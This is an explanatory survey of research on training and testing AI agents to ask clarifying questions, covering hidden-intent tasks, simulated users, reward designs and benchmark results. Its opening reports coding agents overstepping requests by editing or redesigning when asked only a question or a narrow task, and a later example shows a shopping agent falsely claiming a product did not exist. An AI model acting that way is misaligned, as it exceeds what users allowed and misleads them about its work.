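In real sessions, agents also sometimes do more than users ask. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions and classed 10.2% of the episodes in which the agent failed its user as self-initiated overreach. Agents typically took a question as permission to edit, or a narrow task as permission to redesign something. In 39% of the overreach episodes, the agent had also misread what the developer wanted. For agents that offer unprompted help in areas such as finance and travel, *HALO* (2026) attributes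 61% of rejected responses to acting too early or doing too much.

The risk depends on what the agent does with its inference. If it wrongly infers a limit, such as a need to check for backups, the user loses a little time. If it adds an unstated requirement to the requested work and reports it, the user can usually reverse the change. But the user may be unable to undo a refund or recover deleted passwords. Before taking a step that may be irreversible, the agent can show the user what it found and ask for a decision. The shop owner couldn't have told the agent about the double charges, but can easily decide on refunds after seeing the log.

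## How can a model of the user turn a precise task into a vague one?

The shop owner couldn't have warned the agent about the double charges. Researchers who build practice tasks usually start with an easier case, in which a simulated user knows everything the grader checks but leaves part of it out of the opening message. They take a task with a working grader and divide its description in two. The agent reads one part, and the user simulator reveals the other, called the hidden intent, in conversation. The grader stays the same, so it scores attempts at the vague version the same way it scores attempts at the precise one.

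### One function with two descriptions

Suppose a project contains an unfinished function for sharing a restaurant bill. A comment in the file explains that amounts are in cents and that the function must return one whole number per person, in the order of the list. The original prompt is:

> Finish split_bill(total, people). If the total doesn't divide evenly, the people at the start of the list pay one extra cent each until nothing is left over. If the list is empty, raise a ValueError.

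The grader runs three tests:

- A bill of 1,000 cents for three people must give 334, 333 and 333.
- A bill of 1,001 cents for three people must give 334, 334 and 333.
- An empty list must raise a ValueError.

In the vague version, the agent reads only "Can you finish split_bill? It should split a bill fairly between friends." The simulator gets the rules about extra cents and empty lists, with an instruction to reveal each one only if the agent asks about it. In a good attempt, the agent opens the file, learns that shares must be whole cents, and asks who pays when a cent is left over. The simulator replies that the people at the top of the list pay one extra cent each. The agent then asks what should happen if the list is empty, and the simulator answers that an empty list is a mistake and should raise a ValueError. The agent writes the function, and the same three tests score it.

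An agent that doesn't ask has to choose whether the extra cents go to the people at the start of the list, to those at the end, or all to one person, and whether an empty list causes an error or returns an empty result. If it picks at random, it passes all three tests one time in six.

Suppose two of eight attempts ask both questions and pass, while the other six guess and one of them passes. Each pass gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. The attempts that asked therefore get +1.29 each, while the guesses average −0.43. In the closest-number example, where nobody could reply, the attempt that stopped to ask got −1.

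This works only if the opening message, the project and the hidden intent together contain everything the tests check. If the designer left out the rule about empty lists, the simulator might make one up, and the agent would fail the tests for following it. The simulator also must not give the full description every time it is asked "What exactly do you want?", because an agent could then learn to open every task with that question.

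One precise task can yield many vague ones. Hiding one or both of the two rules for the bill gives three vague versions, and a prompt with n separate facts gives 2ⁿ − 1. Most of these wouldn't be worth using, so Pu and colleagues rank facts by how much harm a wrong guess would do and how easily an agent could guess right.

### Why missing information can help training

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthAgent, a method that uses hidden information to train small models to work with software tools. A large language model reads a short description of a person, such as a database engineer. It invents a job for that person, the steps for doing it and a set of tools, then rewrites the job as a short request. One request is about an online shop's checkout service that is returning errors again. Only the simulated user has the information that the company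 has just installed a new version and that the service is running out of memory.

Lyu and colleagues write the division as

s₀ → (I, C), with H(a* | I) ≫ ε.

Here s₀ is all the information at the start, I is the instruction the agent reads, C is the context only the user has, and a* is the best action. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and ε is a small number. The condition requires the instruction alone to leave the best action far from certain. In the bill example, six versions of the function fit the short request. If they are equally likely, H is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The reply about extra cents reduces H to 1 bit, and the reply about empty lists then reduces it to zero.

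Their argument for creating this uncertainty concerns the training update. When a prompt lists every step in order, the agent does nearly the same thing in every attempt. Lyu and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show what this does to the average update at a single step:

‖E[∇log π(a | s) × A(s, a)]‖ ≤ √E[‖∇log π(a | s)‖²] × √Var[A(s, a)].

In this formula, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better that action turns out than the agent's average. If the agent almost always takes the same action, A hardly varies, so the right-hand side is close to zero and the update must be too. Missing information gives the agent a real choice, such as which question to ask first.

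Hiding facts can help here, although it wasted training attempts in the earlier calculation, because Lyu and colleagues start from tasks that are too easy. Attempts at those tasks previously all had the same result, and hiding a fact can make their results differ. In the earlier calculation, the agent solved the full task only half the time and had no user to ask, so hiding facts pushed it towards constant failure.

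But the inequality doesn't guarantee those differences, because H measures uncertainty about the right action, while the variance depends on what the agent does. An agent that never asks and always gives the extra cents to the last person faces 2.6 bits of uncertainty but fails the same way every time. Some models, such as Qwen 3 Coder in *Ambig-SWE*, ask only when the prompt requires it. The opening message in SynthAgent's published sample conversation avoids this problem by including an instruction to ask for clarification if required details are missing.

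The reward also pays for questions directly. With the average written out, it is

R = V × (G + Q) / 2,

where G is the share of the task's goals that the agent achieves and Q is the share of required questions that it asks. V is 0 if the agent does something forbidden and 1 otherwise. In the sample task, the agent has to make a weekly newsletter for an elderly person. The rubric lists seven goals and five matters to raise with the user, and forbids transcribing a voice message without confirming that it lasts no more than 90 seconds. An agent that achieves six goals and raises three of the five matters scores about 0.73. If it also transcribes a message without checking the length, it scores 0. A language model applies the rubric, so SynthAgent creates a new grader along with each task instead of keeping a fixed test.

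The tools are simulated as well. A model invents their output and keeps a record of earlier calls, so that the same call gets the same result in every attempt. Otherwise two agents could do the same thing and score differently by luck. Because the tools are simulated, the simulated user has some freedom to improvise. In the newsletter conversation, the user supplies a link to a recording and says that it lasts 85 seconds, neither of which is in the hidden context. This does no harm because the transcription tool invents the recording's content, a message about planting marigolds. With the split_bill tests, however, a rule improvised by the user could make a correct solution impossible.

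Lyu and colleagues made 15,096 of these tasks and used them, together with about 4,000 mathematics and search problems, to train models with 8 and 14 billion weights. They tested the models on τ²-bench, where the agent serves simulated customers, and on BFCL-V4, a set of function-calling tasks. Across seven test sets, the 8-billion model averaged 42.9%, while a 32-billion model from the same family without this training averaged 36.0%. They also trained versions of the 8-billion model with parts of the method left out.

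| Training of the 8-billion model | Airline | Telecom | Retail | BFCL-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.0% | 8.8% | 32.5% | 28.1% |
| Mathematics and search problems only | 22.0% | 26.1% | 38.2% | 37.9% |
| Tool tasks with full instructions and no user | 22.0% | 28.9% | 35.3% | 39.1% |
| Tool tasks with hidden information and a user | 34.5% | 38.2% | 57.2% | 42.6% |

The tool tasks added almost nothing until they included hidden information. However, the version with full instructions also had no user to talk to, so the last two rows differ in more than hidden information. The largest gains came on the three customer-service sets, so some of the improvement may come from practice in conversation rather than with vague requests.

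One part of BFCL-V4 leaves out a required detail to see whether the agent asks for it, which makes it the most direct test of this skill. The trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 31.0% on it, up from 26.5% without the training. That was the smallest gain on any of the seven test sets, as the other six rose by 12 to 19.5 points. SynthAgent therefore gives good evidence that tasks of this kind improve agents, but weaker evidence that they teach agents to notice missing information.

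### Outcomes that a program can check

Grading can be stricter for travel bookings and shopping carts, because a program can compare the agent's choice with the user's hidden preferences. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses travel-planning tasks in which a user needs, say, a flight and a hotel, and has several preferences about each. The user's opening message contains only the basic trip details. The agent can talk to the user, search a database, or submit an answer. For each part of the trip, the database has three options that satisfy every preference, ten that violate at least one, and five that are irrelevant or absurd, such as a flight lasting 1,000 hours. The cheapest suitable option scores 1, the other two suitable options score 0.8, and anything else scores 0.

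GPT-4o plays the simulated user, which normally reveals a preference only when the agent asks a specific question. If the agent asks whether the user has any preferences for the car, it gets a scripted reply that the question is too vague. If it asks about something the user doesn't mind either way, the user says so. If it asks about a preference the user does have, the user answers indirectly. For example, a user who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule and a wish to spend little time in transit, leaving the agent to infer the preference. After three turns in a row without a question of this last kind, the user volunteers a random preference.

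The eleven models tested did poorly when they could submit only one option for each part of the trip. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.33. An agent that ignored the user and picked at random from the 13 realistic options would average (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 13, or 0.2, and only three models scored clearly above that.

When Qian and colleagues let the agents submit several options and counted only the best one, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, although the share of user preferences it learned fell from 27% to 15%. A reliable check on the outcome isn't enough to make an agent ask questions, because if extra guesses aren't penalized, the agent can cover the possibilities without asking.

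*UserBench* only tested models, but it set aside 2,651 scenarios for training. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later trained agents on several kinds of simulated conversation, including 925 of these travel tasks.

Hugging Face's *Ecom-RLVE* extends the puzzle generators of Zeng and colleagues to online shopping. A program chooses a hidden goal, such as three products in particular versions and quantities, and a language model plays the customer. In the cart-building tasks, the main part of the score depends on how closely the cart matches the goal, with partial credit for getting some of it right. The agent also loses points if its mistakes prolong the conversation or it recommends products it never looked up.

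The generator controls how much the customer leaves out. The customer omits a given constraint 5% of the time at the lowest difficulty, 70% at a medium level and about 80% at the highest. The designers say the score never penalises the agent for information it didn't receive. This is fair, but if the grader ignored every constraint the customer hadn't mentioned, the agent would lose nothing by not asking. Cart building largely avoids this problem because the cart has to match the hidden goal and the customer objects to a wrong item. An agent can still add something and wait for the correction, though this lowers its efficiency score.

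In one published conversation, the agent showed the customer three products without asking any questions. The customer volunteered the charger's power, the type of filter for an air fryer and the size of some tank tops, but the agent still chose the wrong filter and size. After two corrections, it claimed that the right filter didn't exist, although it had seen it in the catalogue. More practice in asking questions would not have helped, because by then the agent had all the information.

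So far, Hugging Face has reported only a short training run of an 8-billion-parameter model on cart building. The agent reached progressively harder levels, which suggests that the set-up can produce useful training updates but doesn't show that the agent got better at serving other customers.

### Working back from a recorded session

In all these tasks, a program or a language model decides what the user leaves out. For *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) instead started from 89 recorded sessions with coding agents, where real people had made the omissions. To test a new agent on the same work, they couldn't just resend the old messages, because a developer who had complained about a premature commit would have no reason to complain to an agent that didn't make one.

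A language model therefore read each session and worked out what the user wanted (the intents), what would satisfy each intent (the criteria), and what led the user to raise or drop it (the conditions). After every turn by the new agent, another model judges which criteria the agent has met and which conditions now hold. The simulator then decides what the user would say next. It gives up on a request if the agent makes no progress on it for four turns.

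In one recorded session, a developer wanted a command to print its help text when run without a required option. The developer also wanted the change made on a separate branch and then reviewed. The review suggested adding a hint about why the help text appeared, and the developer agreed as long as the change was small. In the model of this user, the wish for a hint therefore stays inactive until a review suggests one.

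When a new agent did the job, its first version printed the help text even when the option was present, so the simulated user objected to a mistake the recorded agent had never made. The new agent's review didn't suggest a hint, and the user never asked for one. In a second run, the review made a similar suggestion and the user accepted it. A list of hidden requirements would have included the hint as something the user wanted all along.

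Such reactions are a minority of the conditions. Of the 230 conditions in the 89 sessions, 137 only require the agent to finish something else first. Only 6 of the 491 intents have a condition for dropping them.

To check that the simulator responds to what an agent does, the researchers replayed each session with two agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. The careful agent won 66% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win, compared with 56% when the simulator chose from a script of the user's recorded messages. But in 52% of its replays, the SWE-WhatIf user asked at least once for work the real user never requested.

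The score takes account of the effort an agent demands from its user. A language model judges the share of the session's goals that the agent met, s, and the final score is

s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1),

where n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. An agent that meets 80% of the goals but needs seven messages where the real user sent five gets 0.8 × 6/8, or 0.6.

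By this measure, the best model depended on how much the user said at the start. Among five models, GPT-6 Sol ranked first and Claude Opus 5.5 third on 26 tasks with detailed openings, and they swapped places on 32 tasks with brief ones. Each model attempted each task only once, so the exact order is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that a model can be the best with complete instructions and not with short requests.

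Kim and colleagues have used SWE-WhatIf only to evaluate agents. Training on it would require many more suitable sessions, and its grader is a language model rather than a set of tests.

### Users who cannot answer yet

Kim, who led *SWE-WhatIf*, also led *DiscoverLLM*, which deals with users who don't yet know exactly what they want, like the undecided sales manager or the person who wants an essay in "a unique tone". *DiscoverLLM* represents the user's hidden intent as a tree that runs from broad wishes to specific ones. For example, a user may know only that a poem should include an animal, with "a pet" on the next branch and "a cat" below it. The simulated user can mention a wish only after discovering it, and can discover it only after discovering the broader wish above it.

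The agent moves the user down the tree by asking about a specific possibility or producing something that fits it. If the user has only got as far as "a pet", asking "What type of pet?" does not move them further, but offering a cat lets them recognise that they want one. Several drafts with other pets can also lead the user to ask for something different, and eventually for a cat.

This model supplies the training reward itself:

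R = (newly discovered wishes) − min(λ × max(0, length − τ), 1).

The second part penalises responses longer than a limit τ. λ sets how quickly the penalty grows, and the cap of 1 ensures that it never outweighs discovering a wish. To build the trees, a language model lists every requirement that a finished story, article or drawing satisfies, then makes the list more and more general. The hidden wishes therefore come from a completed work, much as many generated coding prompts come from a completed patch.

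Kim and colleagues used the simulator to train two models with 8 billion weights on writing and drawing tasks, which involve conversation but little of the tool use typical of agents. They scored the models on how many of the user's wishes they uncovered within five turns, excluding wishes that every model or no model found. In creative writing, one model scored 45.2% after training, compared with 39.0% when it only had a prompt telling it to help the user explore. In technical writing, the other model did not improve (49.1% before training and 49.0% after). In drawing, a version of that second model from earlier work, trained mainly to ask clarifying questions, scored 43.0%, while the untrained model scored 45.6%. This suggests that training a model to ask questions may make it less useful to people who don't yet know the answers.

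These scores and the training reward rely on the same account of how people discover what they want. Swapping the language model behind the simulator didn't remove the advantage, but a study with 75 people is a better check. Each person wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the one with the exploratory prompt. If the groups were equal, each had 25 people, and the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. The study gives better support to one of the simulator's assumptions, since only 4 of the 75 conversations included a genuine change of mind, although a short writing task for a research study gives people little reason to reconsider.

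### What every hidden intent assumes

A designer can hide only facts they already know, but people also leave out things they have never thought about. Splitting an existing prompt can't produce a gap that its writer didn't see. *SWE-WhatIf* comes closest to natural omissions, but its language model can reconstruct only wishes that left some trace in the conversation. It also treats anything the user didn't object to as accepted.

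Grading requires a complete answer, so the simulated user has one even where a real person would be indifferent. Few friends care who pays the extra cent, but an agent fails the split_bill tests if it assigns the cent to the wrong person. Training on such tasks rewards agents for asking a question that most people would find tiresome. Accepting any fair division would remove that reward, but the designer would then have to decide which details matter to real users. *UserBench* allows some indifference, since its users have no preference about many things and say so.

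A fixed answer also rules out wishes that users form only in response to the agent's proposals. In *DiscoverLLM*, an agent can uncover a wish already in the tree, but it gets no credit for suggesting something better that the finished work didn't contain.

Most of these simulated users tell the truth whenever the agent asks the right question, and their answers agree with the grader. An agent trained with them has good reason to accept every answer. The TiGanTrans pipeline avoids this because its project owners can be mistaken, and the project's records show when they are. A designer could do the same on a small scale with split_bill by having the user misremember the rule for extra cents and leaving old receipts in the project that show the correct rule. An agent would then pass only if it checked the user's answer against the receipts.

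## When is a question worth asking, and how is that judgement trained?

The bill-splitting tests reward an agent for asking who pays the extra cent, even if the user doesn't care. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the agent's best guess is to be wrong, how much a mistake would matter and how much trouble the question causes the user. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to combine these quantities. Training an agent to make the same judgement is harder, because whoever designs the reward has to put a number on each quantity.

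### The value of an answer

Suppose the sales manager's agent thinks there is a 70% chance that "Ana" means Ana Ruiz and a 30% chance that it means Ana Petrov. Sending the customer list to the right person is worth V, sending it to the wrong one does damage L, and asking costs c, which covers the manager's time and the delay. If the agent guesses, it should pick Ruiz, and the expected result is

0.7V − 0.3L.

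If it asks and the manager gives the right answer, the result is V − c. Asking is therefore better when V − c > 0.7V − 0.3L, which simplifies to

c < 0.3(V + L).

With V = 10 and L = 5, guessing is worth 5.5 on average and asking is worth 10 − c, so asking is better when c is less than 4.5. This threshold is the chance that the guess is wrong, multiplied by the difference in value between a right and a wrong result. If the agent were 95% sure of Ruiz, the threshold would fall to 0.05 × 15, or 0.75.

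This assumes that the manager's answer is always right. If it is right with probability r > 0.7, the threshold becomes (r − 0.7)(V + L). An answer that is right 90% of the time is worth up to 3, but one that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because the agent could do as well by guessing.

The formula also assumes the agent must send the list to somebody. If L rises to 50, the threshold rises to 18, but guessing is worth −8. An agent that can leave the list unsent, at a value of 0, should do that rather than guess, and it should ask only if asking lowers the total value by at most 10.

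### Searching first and fixing mistakes later

The agent may find the answer without asking the manager. Suppose a search of her mailbox carries a penalty of 0.5 and identifies the right Ana 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the agent is still 70% sure of Ruiz and can ask or guess, whichever is better. The table gives the expected value of each plan, with V = 10 and L = 5.

| Cost of a question | Guess | Ask at once | Search first |
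|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 8.6 |

If the manager can answer right away, the agent may as well ask. If she is busy, it should search first and ask only if the search fails. If she is on a plane and a question would hold up the job for hours, it should search and then guess.

Questions are also less valuable when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the manager would notice a wrong choice and could have it corrected, which would reduce the value of the outcome by d in total. Guessing is then worth V − 0.3d, so asking is better only when c < 0.3d. With d = 5, the threshold drops from 4.5 to 1.5. An agent can reasonably skip a question about a draft and still ask before it sends a file outside the company.

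### From one question to a shared game

These calculations draw on two lines of research. Ronald Howard set out the value of information in a 1966 paper, and Rao and Daumé III applied it to clarifying questions in 2018, ranking candidate questions by the expected value of perfect information. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan described what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share the same reward but only the person knows what it depends on. Asking can raise that reward by helping the machine learn the person's goal, but the effort of answering lowers it.

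*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this game into a method called REVOIR, which requires no training. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then drafts questions, simulates how the user would answer under each hypothesis, and estimates how good its result would be after each answer. The agent asks the best question only if the expected improvement over acting now is greater than a penalty for asking.

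REVOIR was tested on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Using Llama 3.1 70B, it satisfied 56% of the preferences of unfamiliar users, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Part of this lead came from including examples of other users' preferences in the prompt. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of preferences, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked only an eleventh as many questions.

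In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct a wrong answer. With a small Llama model, REVOIR then needed fewer questions and corrections in total, as the rule for corrections that take little effort would suggest, while every other method needed more. More reasoning time didn't have the same effect on GPT-5.4-mini. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose an answer.

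REVOIR considers only one question at a time, which can go wrong when several facts are missing. Suppose the agent needs two missing facts to get the job right and would guess each correctly 70% of the time. With the same V and L and a cost of 3.5 per question, guessing both is worth 2.35. Asking about one fact lowers this to 2.0, so an agent that looks only one step ahead does not ask, even though asking about both is worth 3.0. This matters for tasks like those in HiL-Bench, where one unresolved blocker makes the whole job fail.

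### A decision problem with a hidden state

To plan a series of questions, an agent needs a model of the whole conversation. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, use a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for decisions where the agent can't see everything that matters. At turn t the state is

s_t = (x*, i_t, h_t),

where x* is the task the user really has in mind, i_t is how far the user has got in expressing it, and h_t is the conversation so far. The agent sees only h_t. At each turn it sends a message and decides whether to continue talking or commit to a task. The simulated user's intent becomes more specific along the way. In one shopping task it starts with "I need something to keep him busy" and ends with a particular toy excavator.

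To see what the agent believes, the researchers ask it in a separate thread to rank 15 candidate tasks, one of which is right. They score a conversation by

1.5r − 0.02T,

where r runs from 0 if the right task is last in the ranking to 1 if it is first, and T is the number of turns. Moving the right task up one place adds about 0.11, as much as five turns take away, so the score puts a low price on the user's time.

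When requests were very vague, fourteen models picked the right task 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in office work and 32% in command-line jobs. Random choice would be right 7% of the time. GPT-5.4 typically settled on a task after one or two turns, whatever the subject.

Dai and colleagues also had people play the assistant in 50 conversations about five products, with somewhat more concrete requests. People found the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median one. With so few conversations, the lead over the best model could be due to chance. When models read the people's conversations instead of their own, the median model found the right product 49.5% of the time. The models could draw the right conclusion from good questions and answers, so they struggled mainly with conducting the conversation.

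The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the shopping tasks, using the same form of reward, weighted differently. Its success rate on vague requests rose from 15.2% to 19.6% with supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example conversations) and to 23.6% with reinforcement learning. The share of conversations in which it was confident and wrong fell from 53% to 19%, mostly because its confidence fell. That may be the more useful change, since an agent that can detect its own uncertainty can use that to decide when to ask. The gain in accuracy is modest compared with the differences between models. Qwen3.5-35B, from the same family, identified 54% of the products in the full shopping test without this training.

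### Running the agent with and without the question

The most direct way to train the judgement is to measure what a question adds. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, stop a conversation at some point and continue it several times in two ways. In one set of runs the agent carries on as it likes, and in the other it first gets the answer to a particular question. The value of the question is the difference between the average results:

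g = Ū(ask) − Ū(proceed).

If the sales manager's agent guesses and picks the right Ana in seven runs out of ten, it averages 5.5. With the answer, it succeeds in all ten and averages 10. The difference of 4.5 equals the threshold from the decision rule, and the agent doesn't need explicit probabilities to find it. In the runs where the agent proceeds, it can still ask any questions it would have asked unprompted, so g counts only the added benefit.

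These differences train a small predictor, the controller, which estimates the value of a question from the conversation alone. The scores of the individual runs train the agent with a modified version of GRPO. When the agent is in use, the controller asks the user the question with the highest predicted value, provided that value is above zero. A question's value changes as the agent improves, because the agent may get better at using answers or at managing without them. Freezing the controller early in training lowered the results by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

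The base model was Qwen3-4B, and the training and test conversations came from existing benchmarks with simulated users. The table compares CLEAT with the untrained model, GRPO training on the task score alone, and training with a reward for information gain.

| Test | Untrained | Task score only | Information gain | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning with hidden preferences | 26.7% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 63.7% |
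| Asking only when the request is incomplete | 65.7% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 84.0% |
| Airline customer service | 23.8% | 24.3% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Retail customer service | 20.9% | 27.5% | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Telecom customer service | 20.0% | 24.2% | 22.1% | 24.9% |

The second row measures something closest to the judgement in question, and training on task success alone barely changed it. Other baselines came closer to CLEAT on some tests. Supervised fine-tuning reached 50.5% on travel and 77.5% on recognising incomplete requests, and a method that asks when its estimate of the user's intent is uncertain enough reached 33.3% on airline tasks. CLEAT's lead in airline and telecom service is small compared with the variation between runs.

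Replaying a conversation many times is practical for short tasks with a small model. But a coding agent may work for dozens of steps after each question, so researchers have looked for rewards they can compute without finishing the task.

### Paying for information

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question for how much the answer shifts the model's belief towards the user's true goal. If G* is a written description of that goal, n its length in tokens, x the conversation so far, Q the question and A the answer, the reward is

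R = [log P(G* | x, Q, A) − log P(G* | x)] / n.

The model computes both probabilities itself by scoring the goal description with and without the exchange. If it does not ask a question, R is zero.

Ignoring the division by n, the answer "Ruiz" to "Which Ana?" earns 0.36 because it raises the probability of the true goal from 0.7 to 1. The answer "Petrov" earns 1.20 because it raises that probability from 0.3 to 1. The average, weighted by how likely each answer is, is 0.61. It would be the same whether a mistake did no harm or leaked the customer list to a stranger, because V, L and c do not appear in the formula.

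A question can also be informative without helping the agent decide what to do. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an agent has to choose between two flights operated by the same airline but arriving at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers reveals something about the traveller but doesn't help the agent choose, whereas asking about a deadline does. Selecting training questions by information gain produced worse average results in all six tests than selecting them by predicted value. Compared with unguided selection, information gain improved results in four tests but lowered them by 3.3 points in airline service and 2.0 in telecom. Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

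Deng and colleagues trained a separate question-asking model, based on Qwen3-1.7B, that intervenes after an agent's tool call. They trained it on 2,676 points in τ-bench conversations. On 115 new retail tasks, success rose from 16.5% without questions to 18.3% with them, or about two more tasks. On 50 airline tasks, a domain absent from training, it rose from 14.3% to 17.3%, or one or two more tasks. Across five different agents, the average improvement was 3.7%, with 0.3 extra steps per task.

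Training had a clearer effect on the number of questions, which fell from 4.2 to 1.3 per task even though the reward includes no penalty for asking itself. An exchange that makes the true goal look less likely earns a negative reward, which may be enough to discourage pointless questions.

They also tried a reward from a language model that judged the quality of each question. It did equally well on retail tasks, but on airline tasks success fell to 8.0%, well below the result with no questions, so a question can be rated highly without helping to complete the task.

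*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) had more success with judged quality. Its reward is the sum of two scores. The first gives up to one point for correct format, with the model's reasoning and question in separate marked sections. The second is a language model's rating of relevance, clarity, specificity and similar qualities. The reward doesn't include task success. The training data consisted of 25,000 synthetic conversations about bookings and similar errands, written to include ambiguities. On MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about such errands, success rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, compared with 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

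The synthetic conversations were based on MultiWOZ dialogues, so this test was much closer to the training data than the airline tasks were to retail. The format score also favours asking, because a reply gets full marks only if it contains a question. Acikgoz and colleagues report that conversations didn't become longer, but such a reward depends on training examples that need a question.

### Questions that matter and that users can answer

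Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) based a reward for software work on measurements of which information helps. They removed different kinds of information from SWE-bench Verified issues, ran a coding agent on 700 of the resulting versions, and used Shapley values, a method of dividing credit among several factors, to estimate how much each kind contributed to success. Information about the error had the largest weight (0.340), followed by implementation details (0.184), software versions (0.163), reproduction steps (0.143), expected behaviour (0.105) and external references (0.065).

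Their question-asking model, CLARITI, is based on Qwen3 8B. It learned first from 3,000 examples and then by reinforcement learning on another 1,000 issues, all from projects outside the test set. It reads the issue and asks its questions once, before a separate coding agent starts work. The reward is the average of four scores:

- the share of questions whose answers are not already in the issue
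- the share that are specific to this issue, as opposed to stock questions
- the share that the user can answer, meaning that the answer is in the full version of the issue
- the average weight of the information the questions ask for.

A set of questions that falls below the minimum on one score gets zero and skips the rest. This order prevents the model from scoring well by asking questions that the user can certainly answer but that the issue already answers. For example, if the issue says that a build fails with exit code 1, the model could ask for the exit code.

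The tests used 250 shortened issues, with GPT-5 playing the user. The same coding agent, based on Seed-OSS-36B, did the repair in every row of the table.

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
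| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| No questions, full issue | 41.6% | 0 | |

CLARITI solved three more issues than GPT-5, effectively a tie, but asked 41% fewer questions. Its questions recovered 75% of the success lost to missing information, compared with 69% for GPT-5's. In one case where GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, CLARITI asked no questions.

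Even so, nearly two thirds of CLARITI's questions failed to obtain missing information that the user had. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from the version without the answerability score that unanswerable questions harm the repair by cluttering the agent's instructions. The other results in the table give little support for this conclusion. The version without answerability solved 24.4% of issues, but GPT-5 Nano solved 29.6% with the same share of answerable questions. The version without relevance solved 32.0%, although both versions asked about 0.9 answerable questions per issue. The measure may miss something about the questions, or the training runs may differ by chance.

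The relevance weights are also uncertain, because their confidence intervals overlap. They rank expected behaviour below software versions, which conflicts with RealSWE, where leaving out the expected behaviour did the most harm and leaving out software versions or reproduction steps did no significant harm. RealSWE kept error messages in every request, so it couldn't measure how much error information matters, but that doesn't explain the difference in ranking. If the weights are wrong, training steers the model towards the wrong questions. Expected behaviour accounts for 17% of CLARITI's questions, compared with 22% of GPT-5's.

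### Charging for the user's effort

CLARITI asks fewer questions than GPT-5 without any explicit price on them. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, set one. Their training environment, UserVille, rewrites precise prompts as vague ones and adds simulated users with different tastes in conversation. Some want short questions, some want all the questions at once, and some want none. The training method, PPP, adds three rewards:

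R = task score + effort score + preference score.

The effort score depends on how much effort each question requires from the user. A question is low-effort if the original precise prompt contains the answer, medium-effort if the user can't or won't answer, and high-effort if the user would have to do extra work, such as reading documentation or exploring the code. The agent loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one, and gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort. It gains another 0.05 for following the user's preferences and loses points for violating them.

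Before comparing attempts, the researchers limit the total to the range from 0 to 1. An attempt with a perfect task score therefore gains nothing from the bonuses. A failed attempt gets 0 whether it asked one high-effort question or three. A failed attempt with well-chosen questions in the user's preferred style can get 0.1, so the agent still has some reason to ask good questions when it can't finish the task.

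Seed-OSS-36B was trained on two kinds of tasks, with GPT-5 Nano as the user. In the coding tasks, the agent names the functions that need changing, which takes much less compute than a full repair. In the research tasks, it answers hard questions by searching documents. The table shows the effect of removing parts of the reward, and its last two columns give results for the coding tasks.

| Model or reward | Functions found (F1) | Research answers correct | Low-effort sessions | Preferences followed |
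|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 22.5% | 36.6% | 13.0% |
| Before training | 38.6 | 18.2% | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task score only | 56.8 | 25.5% | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Task and effort scores | 55.5 | 26.6% | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| All three scores | 56.3 | 26.6% | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Averaged over six measures, the full method scored 16.7 points higher than its base model and 21.6 points higher than GPT-5. Most of the lead over GPT-5 comes from the measures of effort and preference, which the reward trains directly. The two are level on finding functions. Training on the task score alone produced an agent that was just as good at finding functions, so the other two rewards mainly reduced the burden on the user, who has to answer the questions.

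The trained agent asked at least one question for every vague coding prompt, up from half of them before training, and seldom asked when the prompt was precise. In a test with full repairs of 100 issues, its success rate on vague prompts rose from 29% to about 36%, while the number of questions rose from 0.1 to 1.8 per issue. Its success rate on precise prompts fell from 55.8% to 53.0%, so learning to handle vague prompts may have made it slightly worse at precise ones.

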